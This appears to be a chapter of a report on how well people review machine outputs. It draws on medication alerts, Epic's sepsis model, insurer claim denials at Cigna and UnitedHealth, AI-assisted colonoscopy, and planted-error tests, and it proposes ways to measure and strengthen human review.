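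Automatic defences can help a grid survive a disturbance. In 2022, during a seven-second fault on the Swedish grid, 35 voltage-control devices switched automatically in quick succession, and EPRI credits them with helping to prevent a collapse. In July 2021, Spain and Portugal lost their connection to the rest of the European grid for about an hour. ACER's *Final report on the power system separation of Iberia from Continental Europe* (2022) describes how relays disconnected some customers and the system survived without major damage. The same kind of scheme could not save the system in 2025, when the problem was high voltage rather than a shortage of power, so that blackout alone doesn't show that such schemes don't work.

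It can be hard even to decide whether an intervention succeeded. ENTSO-E's panel considers that Spanish and French operators calmed the swings just after noon on 28 April 2025. EPRI found that the grid had almost no ability to damp swings in the periods it studied, and concluded that the operators had treated the symptoms. Their measures also raised the voltage, which left the grid closer to the limit ten minutes later. If the grid had stayed up until evening, the operators' work at noon would probably have been recorded as a routine success or not recorded at all.

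Accident records also omit failures that do no harm, so they can mislead in the other direction. If FirstEnergy's alarms had failed on an afternoon when no line touched a tree, the operators would have been just as unaware, and the public would never have heard of it. Knight's 97 emails would have gone unread on any other morning too. Lapses of attention are probably far more common than accidents, because an accident usually requires a lapse and a dangerous fault at the same time.

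A fairer estimate would need records of ordinary days. NERC already asks companies, through its event analysis programme, to report when a control centre cannot monitor or control the grid for 30 minutes or more, even if no customer loses power. After the Iberian blackout, the European panel similarly recommended that grid companies routinely investigate every unexpected disconnection of a power plant in normal operation, which could reveal wrong settings before they contribute to a blackout. If the companies also recorded who noticed each event, how long it took and what they did, they could begin to calculate how often people step in successfully.

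## What happens when people approve machine outputs all day?

Hospitals already keep detailed records of how doctors respond to software warnings in their routine work. When a doctor enters a prescription, software checks it against the patient's allergies, other drugs, age and kidney function, and shows a warning if it finds a possible problem. The doctor can change the prescription or override the warning, and the software logs the choice.

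### Medication warnings

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of these logs. Doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of warnings, depending on the study. In most of the studies, pharmacists or doctors then reviewed the overrides and judged between 29% and 100% of them appropriate.

The override rate counts doctors' overrides of wrong warnings and of correct ones alike. A study of outpatients by Nanji and colleagues, one of the 23, shows how little we can learn from the rate alone.

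| Type of warning | Warnings overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% |
| Interaction between drugs | 60% | 12% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% |

Doctors overrode allergy and kidney warnings at almost the same rate, but reviewers judged most of the allergy overrides to be right and most of the kidney overrides to be wrong. Overriding an allergy warning is often right because the allergy list is out of date or the patient has taken the drug before without trouble. However, the reviewers' judgements are less reliable than they look. Across the studies, they approved anywhere from none to 95% of the overrides of drug interaction warnings, so either the warnings or the reviewers' standards must differ a lot between hospitals.

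A high override rate can be reasonable because many alerts are irrelevant. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* describes a Korean hospital whose software raised 39,286 alerts in less than a year, about one for every ten medication orders. Reviewers examined 382 of them and found 28, or 7.3%, clinically relevant, so a doctor who judged each of these alerts correctly would have overridden about 93% of them. The reviewers had picked drugs whose alerts doctors often override, so the share of relevant alerts may be higher across all drugs.

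A doctor who reads every warning and one who has stopped reading them can have the same override rate. Suppose two doctors each receive 1,000 warnings, of which 73 matter. The first reads them all and overrides the 927 irrelevant ones. The second dismisses 927 at random without reading them. Both have an override rate of 93%. If the hospital reviews only the overrides, it will find that all of the first doctor's were appropriate and so were about 93% of the second's, even though the second ignored about 68 of the 73 warnings that mattered. To tell the two apart, the hospital has to identify the relevant warnings and count how many of them each doctor followed.

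Some evidence suggests that prescribers override warnings by habit. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, the 40 prescribers who received the most kidney warnings overrode 90.5% of them, compared with 70% for everyone else. These 40 may have had more patients with long-standing kidney disease, whose doses they had already considered. But reviewers judged only 29% of a sample of overrides appropriate, and the doctors who overrode most often did slightly worse than the others. The five studies in Poly and colleagues' review that looked at harm all linked inappropriate overrides to more injuries from drugs.

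Doctors do respond to a warning that gives them new information. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examines 2,361 alerts for patients whose genes make them slow to clear certain painkillers from the body. Doctors accepted 63% of the alerts overall, but only 40% when the patient had taken such painkillers before. The study's figures imply that they accepted 96% for the remaining patients. The doctors were evidently reading these warnings, though a drug may still harm a patient who has tolerated it so far.

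Software can also force people to act on an alert. One hospital sorted its prescription alerts into three levels. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings 54% and reminders 1%. The 97% mostly reflects how strongly the software blocks a prescription, as with Citigroup's hard blocks. The hospital showed its doctors about 52,000 reminders, and these changed 517 prescriptions.

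### Epic's sepsis alerts

Medication warnings mostly follow fixed rules, but other alerts come from predictive models. The best-studied example is meant to detect sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the patient's own organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the signs are easy to miss. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes the record-keeping software used by more than half of American hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes.

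*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model, which hundreds of hospitals had already adopted, on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays but caught only 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. Staff who examined each patient only at the first alert would have had to see about eight patients to find one with sepsis. If they had responded to every alert, the figure would have been 109, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

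Doctors had already spotted many of the 843 patients. Only 183 of them had not received antibiotics promptly, so the model flagged about 38 patients for each one whose treatment it might have sped up.

Epic had reported much better results. The usual measure is the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5, the Michigan team found 0.63, and Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes a member of the team, Karandeep Singh, who didn't think Epic had miscalculated. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model can score well on that test by detecting signs that doctors already suspect sepsis. A later study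 of 77,000 patients, described in University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), likewise found that the model looked accurate largely because of predictions it made after tests or treatment had begun.

Those results concern the original model. Epic released a second version in 2022, and by August 2025 it was running in 731 hospitals, though more than 100 health care organisations still used the first. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version on 227,091 stays and emergency visits in four health systems. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested it at three hospitals near Boston, where it ran without showing staff the scores.

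| | Original model, Michigan | Version 2, four health systems | Version 2, Boston area |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.63 | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Sepsis cases flagged | 33% | 60% (set by the researchers) | 62% |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 12% | 13% to 26% | 14.5% |
| Patients flagged per true case | 8 | 4 to 8 | 7 |

The three studies defined sepsis differently, so the columns are only roughly comparable. But the four health systems also ran the old model in the background, and the new one did better at every site. When it was right, its first alert typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis. This is an advance, although the study did not test whether fewer patients died. It also left out patients who became septic in their first hour, before a blood count was available. These patients made up 30% of the cases at Michigan.

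There are still many false alarms, partly because only about 3% of the patients had sepsis. At that rate, even a good model flags more patients without sepsis than with it. The table also makes the model look better because it counts patients rather than the alerts staff have to deal with. Tuttle and colleagues checked the scores hour by hour to see whether sepsis followed within eight hours. On this measure there were 24 false alerts for every true one, and the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62. A nurse who spent five minutes on each alert would need about two hours to find one true case.

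Hospitals often reduce the burden by muting a patient's alerts for some hours after the first. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing. They think early false alarms silenced later, correct ones in the same patients. They used Epic's standard version, and one adjusted to local patients would probably do better. These figures show how much checking staff would have to do, but not how often they ignored a correct alert.

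### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

American health insurers employ doctors, known as medical directors, to review claims. In many states a doctor must review a claim before the insurer can refuse to pay on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that Cigna's doctors had been signing refusals in bulk. Cigna's system, PxDx, compares the code for each test or treatment with the code for the patient's diagnosis. Cigna pays if the pair is on an approved list and otherwise sends the claim to a medical director. According to internal documents, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50.

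An adult reads about 240 words a minute, or roughly five words in 1.2 seconds, which is enough time to take in the name of a test and a diagnosis but not to open a patient's file. An average of 1.2 seconds also equals one minute for a batch of 50, so a doctor could have glanced down a list of codes and stopped at an odd one. Whether that counts as a review depends on whether two codes are enough to decide what a patient needs.

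According to the documents, one medical director refused 121,000 claims in two months. A doctor who did nothing else for 40 eight-hour days would have had 9.5 seconds for each claim, enough time to read about 38 words. This estimate doesn't depend on the 1.2-second figure.

Spending five minutes on each of the 300,000 refused claims would have taken 25,000 hours, or two months' work for 78 full-time doctors. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna used to pay many small claims without looking at them. In terms of the referral rule, a review cost more than it could save. PxDx removed most of that cost. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million. That is about $135 per refusal, which would not have covered a proper review.

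Cigna disputes much of this account and called the claim that its doctors reject cases without examining them "incorrect". According to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, the company says a physician reviews each mismatched claim individually and receives no more than 50 at a time. Cigna (2023) says PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and that nobody goes without care because of it, since the review happens after treatment. The company also says in its fact sheet that 94% of the claims are paid automatically and that the system only matches codes, without algorithms or AI.

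Even if they are true, most of these points don't rebut the allegation. No doctor needs to see 94% of the claims, and the dispute is about the other 6%. Whether code matching counts as AI also matters little, because a doctor can approve a simple list's output just as carelessly as a neural network's.

Appeals are a weak safeguard here, because Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal. If a tenth of the 300,000 refusals were wrong (an invented figure) and 5% of those patients appealed successfully, 28,500 wrong refusals would stand. One patient, a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test that had shown he was deficient. Cigna rejected his first appeal, saying he had no previously documented deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test.

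Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. In March 2025 the judge let part of the case proceed but dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits, with permission to amend them (Bloomberg Government, *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead*, 2025). In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx to decide whether some services were medically necessary but denied that its decisions broke the law. One of the three remaining named plaintiffs withdrew in August 2026 (*Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas*, 2026). Later that month the two sides proposed a schedule for arguing until March 2027 over whether the case can proceed as a class action (*Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines*, 2026). A similar suit is under way in Connecticut. Neither side has yet had to prove at trial how the doctors reviewed claims.

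### UnitedHealth's predicted stays

The UnitedHealth dispute involves larger sums and patients still receiving care. Its subsidiary naviHealth developed nH Predict, a program that estimates how long an older patient will need care in a facility after leaving hospital. Patients and their families sued in 2023, alleging that the company used the program to refuse care their insurance should have covered, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026).

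InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* recounts a report by the news site STAT that managers set staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. For a projected 20-day stay, 1% is about five hours. If the goal applied to each patient, employees had almost no room to disagree with the algorithm, however much time they spent on the case. If it applied to an average, they could offset one patient's longer stay with another's shorter one, but would still be under pressure to match the algorithm overall.

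UnitedHealth says the program doesn't decide anything. According to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson for Optum, the part of the company that includes naviHealth, said that the program helps staff tell families what care a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. SCHUFA made much the same argument about its credit scores, but the EU's Court of Justice looked at how strongly lenders relied on them. The American case concerns insurance contracts rather than data protection, but internal records of how often staff departed from the prediction would be useful evidence in either case.

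The plaintiffs may get some of those records. In March 2026 a magistrate judge granted at least part of their request for six of seven categories of documents, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. In August the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence against repaying part of customers' premiums, as the *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) shows. The court had not decided whether the case could proceed as a class action or whether the refusals were wrongful.

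### California's SB 1120

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids health insurers to let software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may make that decision, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Any software the insurer uses in the process must also take account of the individual patient and can't rely only on group data.

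The law covers algorithms and other software tools as well as AI, so an insurer would gain little by arguing that its system only matches codes. It also applies to reviews after treatment. Software can still approve claims by itself, which makes sense if the main concern is patients being wrongly refused care.

SB 1120 sets no minimum time for a review and no limit on how many cases a doctor may handle in a day. A doctor who signed 50 refusals in a minute could hardly have considered 50 medical histories, but a regulator would need the insurer's logs to prove it. If an insurer instead gave its doctors two minutes per case and a summary written by the software, it would be harder to judge whether the review was enough, because the doctors would have considered each patient's history only as the software presented it.

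The law also has limited reach, because federal law largely stops states from regulating the private Medicare plans at issue in the UnitedHealth case and health plans that employers fund themselves.

### Do doctors lose skill when AI helps them?

Insurance reviewers may approve too quickly because of how their employer organises the work, but Bainbridge argued that even a conscientious person gets worse at a task by leaving it to a machine. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the live video.

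In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy at the end of 2021 and then used it only on some days. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *AI exposure may reduce polyp detection skills*.

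All the doctors were experienced, which makes the result more worrying, but the study was observational. Nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI, and there was no comparison group that never used it, so another change that winter could have caused the drop.

The workload did change. The centres did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI, and busier doctors may look less carefully. The patients may also have differed in ways that age and sex don't capture, such as whether they came for routine screening or because of symptoms. The detection rate with AI in the second period is another reason for caution. It was 25.3%, lower than the doctors' rate without AI a few months earlier. That gap is small enough to be chance, but many trials have found that AI raises detection, so something besides the software may have lowered detection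 rates in the second period.

Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may not have lost any skill, since three months is a short time to forget something they had done thousands of times. They may instead have got used to waiting for the software to mark a spot, and so searched less actively on days without it. Detection rates alone don't show which happened, but a change of habit might be quick to reverse, while lost skill would take practice to rebuild.

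Other evidence suggests the opposite. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the results of a study by Okumura and colleagues a reassuring signal. Software that keeps pointing out subtle growths may teach some doctors to see them, while others come to depend on it. Budzyń and colleagues stress the limits of their study's design and call for more research, according to Scimex.

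The harm from a loss of this size would depend on how often doctors have to work without the software. Suppose AI raises detection from 28% to 34% while it is running, but using it lowers detection to 22% when it is off. Patients gain overall if it is available for more than half of colonoscopies. At a hospital where it fails one day a year, the harm would be small. But a hospital that uses AI only in its main building could be making care worse for patients at its smaller clinics, and a hospital-wide average might hide this.

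## Which changes make human review work better?

If doctors search less carefully when software marks suspicious spots, a hospital can change how they use the software. Researchers have tested only some of the many remedies proposed for weak review, mostly in medicine, at airports or in psychology laboratories. None of the tests below took place in a grid control room or a bank.

| Remedy | Who took part in the tests | Main cost |
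|---|---|---|
| Answering before seeing the machine's answer, or a forced wait | Members of the public | Time, and users dislike it |
| Explanations | Members of the public, doctors | Can make a wrong answer more convincing |
| Training | Doctors | Hours away from work |
| Checklists | Medical physicists | Little, if the list is short |
| A second independent reader | Radiotherapy staff, students | Up to twice the staff |
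| Breaks and time limits | Mammogram readers, airport screeners | More staff |
| Practice without the machine | No direct test | Losing the machine's help |
| Planted errors | Airport screeners, students, medical physicists | Making them realistic and removing them safely |

### Answering first

If a radiologist records an opinion before seeing the software's result, the software can't influence that opinion. The record also lets the hospital check how often the software changed the radiologist's mind, and whether the change was for the better.

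In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this idea with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, then a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in three-quarters of the meals. In some versions, its suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. In others, participants had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the suggestion.

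| Right ingredient chosen | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Suggestion delayed or on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The delays more than tripled participants' success rate when the AI was wrong, but they still did much worse on those meals than people without AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that the delays also made people reject some good suggestions. The figures in the table imply that participants got about 67% of the meals right with a delay and 72% without one when the AI was right. If that difference is real, a rough estimate is that a delay improves overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time, and few hospitals would use a program with that error rate.

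The three kinds of delay worked about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than waiting. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the versions that most reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy thinking hard, and a hospital can't assume that all its reviewers do.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking reviewers short questions at high-stakes moments, such as what evidence would change their mind, but they don't test this. A dispatcher might think about such a question if it appeared once a week, but would probably type the same reply every time if it appeared with every alarm.

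### Explanations, training and checklists

Explanations are easy to add, but the participants who got only 8% of the misleading meals right had been given one. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people treat an explanation as a general sign that the system is competent instead of examining its content. The heatmaps in Jabbour's study of hospital clinicians helped only slightly, if at all. An explanation is probably most useful when it points to something the reviewer can check elsewhere, such as a reading from a second meter.

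The Pakistani trial showed that bad advice can still mislead doctors after a 20-hour course. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that more specific training, in which people practise on the system's actual errors, helps them recognise such errors later.

Checklists have better evidence from medicine. In *Development and validation of a checklist* (Nealon, Court and colleagues, 2022), eight physicists each reviewed ten radiotherapy plans made by software, five of which contained planted errors. They found 27 of the 40 errors. Two weeks later they reviewed ten similar plans with a checklist and found 35 of 40, though some of that improvement may have come from practice. In a second test, the researchers randomly assigned trainees to work with or without a shorter checklist. Those without it found 21 of 40 errors and those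 with it found 21 of 30, a difference that could be due to chance.

The original checklist had 90 items, and most of the physicists thought it was too long. The revised one had 18, covering the errors this kind of software was most likely to make. Participants said that the lists didn't lengthen their reviews. However, Nealon and colleagues don't report how many sound plans the reviewers wrongly flagged, so the net benefit is unknown. Everyone also received videos and documents explaining the likely errors, but only 60% of the physicists and 29% of the trainees went through all of them, which suggests that handing out materials isn't enough to train reviewers.

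### A second reader

A second reader can catch errors the first one misses but can also spoil more correct decisions. Suppose the hypothetical bank gives its riskiest 500 decisions to two analysts, who can't see each other's answers. As before, 50 of the decisions are wrong, and each analyst catches 70% of errors and spoils 2% of correct decisions. If their mistakes are independent, the results are as follows.

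| Who can overturn the software | Errors caught | Correct decisions spoiled | Net errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One analyst working alone | 35 | 9 | 26 |
| Either of two analysts | 45.5 | 17.8 | 27.7 |
| Two analysts, only if they agree | 24.5 | 0.2 | 24.3 |

When all errors are equally bad, the second analyst adds almost nothing. If a missed error is 50 times as bad as a false override, letting either analyst overturn the software is clearly worthwhile. In practice the gain will be smaller, because two people looking at the same misleading score tend to make the same mistake. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), some experiments on searching for rare targets found that a second searcher reduced the extra misses that rarity causes, and others did not.

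A second check helps more if it uses different evidence from the first. In radiotherapy research by Ford and colleagues, cited by Nealon and colleagues, a physicist's review caught 63% of errors, and all the checks together caught 97% before they affected a patient. The other checks included reviews by a doctor and a radiation therapist, and a measurement of the radiation beam. A bank could have one analyst study a payment while another phones the customer.

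### Breaks, limits and practice

EU rules allow airport screeners to view X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) point out in *Why stop after 20 minutes?* that this limit is a precaution without clear evidence behind it. They had screeners work for an hour in a simulation, some with ten-minute breaks and some without. Performance didn't fall in either group, although the breaks reduced distress.

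*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analysed the real work of 360 readers in England, who examined the mammograms of more than a million women. The readers found cancer at the same rate throughout sessions of up to 200 women. Over a session, the share of women they recalled for more tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, almost entirely because they raised fewer false alarms, and the time they spent on each woman fell from 74 seconds to 55.

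In part of the study, two readers examined the same women's images in opposite orders. Both showed the pattern, so easier cases at the end can't explain it. But these readers chose when to take breaks, so the result supports letting experts set their own pace and doesn't show that an employer could safely forbid breaks. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also describe a Norwegian study in which readers found slightly fewer cancers as a session went on.

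A cap on cases per hour has to fit the task. Half of the English mammogram examinations took 36 seconds or less, a pace of 100 or more an hour, so a cap of 60 would slow down many competent readers. Even a cap of 1,000 would have ruled out the pace reported at Cigna, which works out to 3,000 an hour. A cap can prevent reviews too fast for a person to have read the case, but it doesn't ensure that slower reviews are careful.

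Another proposal is to rotate reviewers. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, the consultant Leigh Coney recommends that banks move AI reviews between teams and appoint a different "AI skeptic" each week to look for missed errors. Newcomers may question what regular reviewers have stopped noticing, but they also know less about the work. The article reports no test of the proposal.

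Bainbridge long ago proposed regular practice without the machine to keep skills from fading. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article from July 2026, compares this to pilots flying without autopilot and recommends that employers require it. Nobody seems to have tested how much practice reviewers of AI need, and practising on real cases can do more harm than good. In the invented colonoscopy example, AI raised detection by 6 percentage points while it was running, but using it lowered doctors' unaided detection by 6 points. If working unaided one day in ten fully preserved their skill, patients on those days would still lose the 6 points that AI adds, an average loss of 0.6 points across all patients. If the software were otherwise unavailable for 5% of colonoscopies, the preserved skill would gain back only 0.3 points. It would be better for the hospital's doctors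 to practise on recorded videos, and grid operators can use simulators in the same way.

### Planted errors

At many airports, software inserts an image of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the system reveals that the threat was fictional. This method, called *threat image projection*, lets the airport measure each screener's catch rate. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who score too low must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes the system.

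Screeners at the airport in that study caught 88% of the planted threats, but some of the images were recognizable as fakes. When 51 screeners rated a sample of 600 images, they judged that 34% looked artificial or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They said this of 65% of the threats inserted among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those inserted into bags. Screeners may therefore catch fewer than 88% of real weapons. In an undercover operation that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues mention, screeners missed more than 70% of mock weapons and explosives.

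Planted errors can also make reviewers better at finding real ones. Becker and colleagues had students look for a letter T or O among similar shapes. Each target appeared in only a tenth of the ordinary trials. In one experiment, adding trials with a target, followed by feedback, raised the share of targets found in the ordinary trials from 68% to 76%, without more false alarms. The researchers think this works because the added trials make targets seem more common. But in another experiment, students who saw only one of the two letters in the added trials got no better at finding the other. So planting only wrong addresses may not help a bank's analysts spot fraud.

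Hospitals have begun to test human review by planting errors. In *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors* (Court, Douglas and colleagues, 2026), five physicists reviewed 20 automatically generated plans for treating prostate cancer. Some plans had the wrong dose, and others had the wrong margin, the extra border around the target that allows for movement and error. The researchers report that the physicists caught 80% of the wrong doses and never flagged a correct one.

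The physicists did much worse on margins. Two of the five never commented on margins and missed every error. The other three caught every error but also flagged between 37% and 87% of the correct plans. Labelling the wrong margins "NonStandardMargin" made no difference. The overall catch rate for margin errors was 60%, although each physicist caught either all of them or none. The three who checked margins would look perfect if the study had reported only catch rates and left out false flags.

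### How to measure oversight

A bank, hospital or grid company could measure its own reviewers as follows.

1. Collect the machine's real mistakes and plant similar ones, including cases where it should have raised a warning and didn't.
2. Mix them into ordinary work at a low rate. Tell reviewers that the programme exists, but not which cases are planted.
3. Make sure that a planted error can't take effect if the reviewer misses it. Where this isn't possible, as in a live grid control room, use a simulator.
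4. Include outputs that are known to be correct, and count how many the reviewers change.
5. Give some of the same cases to people who can't see the machine's output, for comparison.
6. Calculate the catch rate and the false override rate for each kind of error, with a range for the uncertainty. Repeat the test when the software or workload changes.

If reviewers catch *k* of *n* planted errors, a standard formula for the 95% range (the Wilson interval) is

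(*k* + 1.92 ± 1.96√(*k*(*n* − *k*)/*n* + 0.96)) / (*n* + 3.84).

In an invented example, the bank's analysts catch 14 of 20 planted errors, a rate of 70% with a 95% range of roughly 48% to 85%. They also spoil 4 of 200 correct decisions, or 2%, with a range of 0.8% to 5%. If a missed error and a spoiled decision cause equal losses and reviews are free, the break-even error probability could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%, depending on which ends of the two ranges the bank uses. The bank could almost justify reviewing decisions at random if the break-even were 1%, while at 9% review would barely be worthwhile for the riskiest 500.

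If analysts catch 140 of 200 planted errors, the range for the catch rate narrows to 63–76%. Planting five errors a day among the 500 reviews would produce 200 in 40 working days. The formula assumes each result is independent, so the true range is wider if a few analysts handle most of the planted errors.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that people may try to score well on the measure rather than serve its purpose. An analyst who could lose a bonus for missing a planted error might start flagging everything. Counting how often analysts override correct decisions would reveal this. Coney's proposal for banks is gentler because it would share the results anonymously with the whole team.

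### What a reviewer needs

Sterz and colleagues argue that a person's oversight is effective only if four conditions hold. When reviewers catch few errors, checking these conditions can help a firm find the cause, which the catch rate alone doesn't show.

| Condition | Meaning | Example of its absence |
|---|---|---|
| Power to intervene | The reviewer can make a real difference to the system or its effects | A stop button that doesn't work |
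| Access to relevant knowledge | The reviewer knows enough about the risk and how to reduce it | FirstEnergy's operators, who didn't know that their alarms had failed |
| Self-control | The reviewer can choose an action and carry it out | Watching driverless cars for so long that anyone's mind would wander |
| Fitting intentions | The reviewer wants to reduce the risk, with due regard to other interests | A prejudiced reviewer who overturns good decisions about minority applicants |

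Sterz and colleagues require the first three conditions for moral responsibility as well. So a reviewer without the necessary power or information is not an effective safeguard, and it is unfair to blame them. People in that position seem to sense this. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on overseeing a drone that crashed, participants who had no meaningful choice felt that they knew less and had less to do with the crash.

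Employers can also weaken a reviewer's intention to do the job well. Sterz and colleagues note that a reviewer who must write a report after every override may let a wrong output stand to avoid the work. Tedious tasks can have the same effect. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline cases or on the AI's known weaknesses, which amounts to choosing a referral rule.

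The four conditions deliberately don't specify how much power or knowledge is enough, because that depends on the task. Checking that reviewers meet them therefore can't replace measuring how well reviewers catch errors. The three radiotherapy physicists who checked margins had the authority, time and motivation to do it well, and only the test with planted errors showed that their methods of measuring margins were too unreliable.

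### Does weak oversight do harm?

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, argues that requiring human review can be worse than useless. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green examined 41 policy documents and concluded that they rely on oversight that most research suggests people can't reliably provide. The promise of review makes a faulty tool seem safe enough to use, and the agency can blame the reviewer when the tool does harm.

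One of Green's examples is a 2016 ruling by Wisconsin's Supreme Court, which let judges consider a program's estimate of whether a defendant would reoffend. The court worried about errors and bias in the program but relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the estimate. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because the estimate is useful only if it can change sentences, in which case it needs to be accurate.

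In another example, blame shifted from a faulty system to the people using it. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed sloppy investigators. The investigators could have done better, but they hadn't chosen the system.

Green would make agencies justify an algorithm before they use it. An agency would have to show that it is acceptable to use an algorithm for the decision, that the algorithm is reliable enough, and that people can oversee it in the way the agency plans. The evidence would come from experiments, preferably with members of the public first and then with the professionals who will do the job. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report, and monitoring would continue after the launch. The agency couldn't use human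 review to justify the algorithm without showing that the review works.

There is still a good case for keeping imperfect review. The hypothetical bank's analysts miss 30% of the errors that reach them but still remove a net 26 errors a day. In radiotherapy, a physicist's review misses more than a third of errors but is a valuable part of a system that catches nearly all of them. Gaube and colleagues likewise treat human oversight as one of several layers of protection. Review can also make a person responsible for the decision and show respect to those it affects, such as a refused borrower who wants someone to listen.

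Requiring proof that human review works before a tool is used also has drawbacks. Experiments with planted errors don't reliably predict what share of errors reviewers will catch at work, so an agency might pass the test and still have weak review, or delay a tool that would have helped. A limited trial with planted errors and a second check on every case would give better evidence, though it would expose some people to the system before anyone knew how well review worked.

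Much of this is compatible with Green's position. Green doesn't want algorithms to run without reviewers, and accepts that better design could improve review. The disagreement is about who should have to prove whether review works. For government decisions about prison or welfare, where the person affected can't go elsewhere and the agency can easily shift blame, it seems right to make the agency show that it does. The case for requiring this proof is weaker for a tool that drafts outage reports, because a mistake is easier to reverse. Green also objects that even perfect review would make an unjust use, such as mass surveillance, look legitimate. That is a reason to ban the use, whatever one thinks of review.

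### Letting another machine check

Some errors are best handled automatically, without relying on people to find them. A program can instantly compare a radiotherapy margin with the hospital's standard, whereas physicists struggled to measure the margin by hand. Court and colleagues recommend default margins, a warning when someone changes them, and automatic verification. Citigroup's block on an order's total value and automatic control of Spain's reactors also work without a person having to spot the error.

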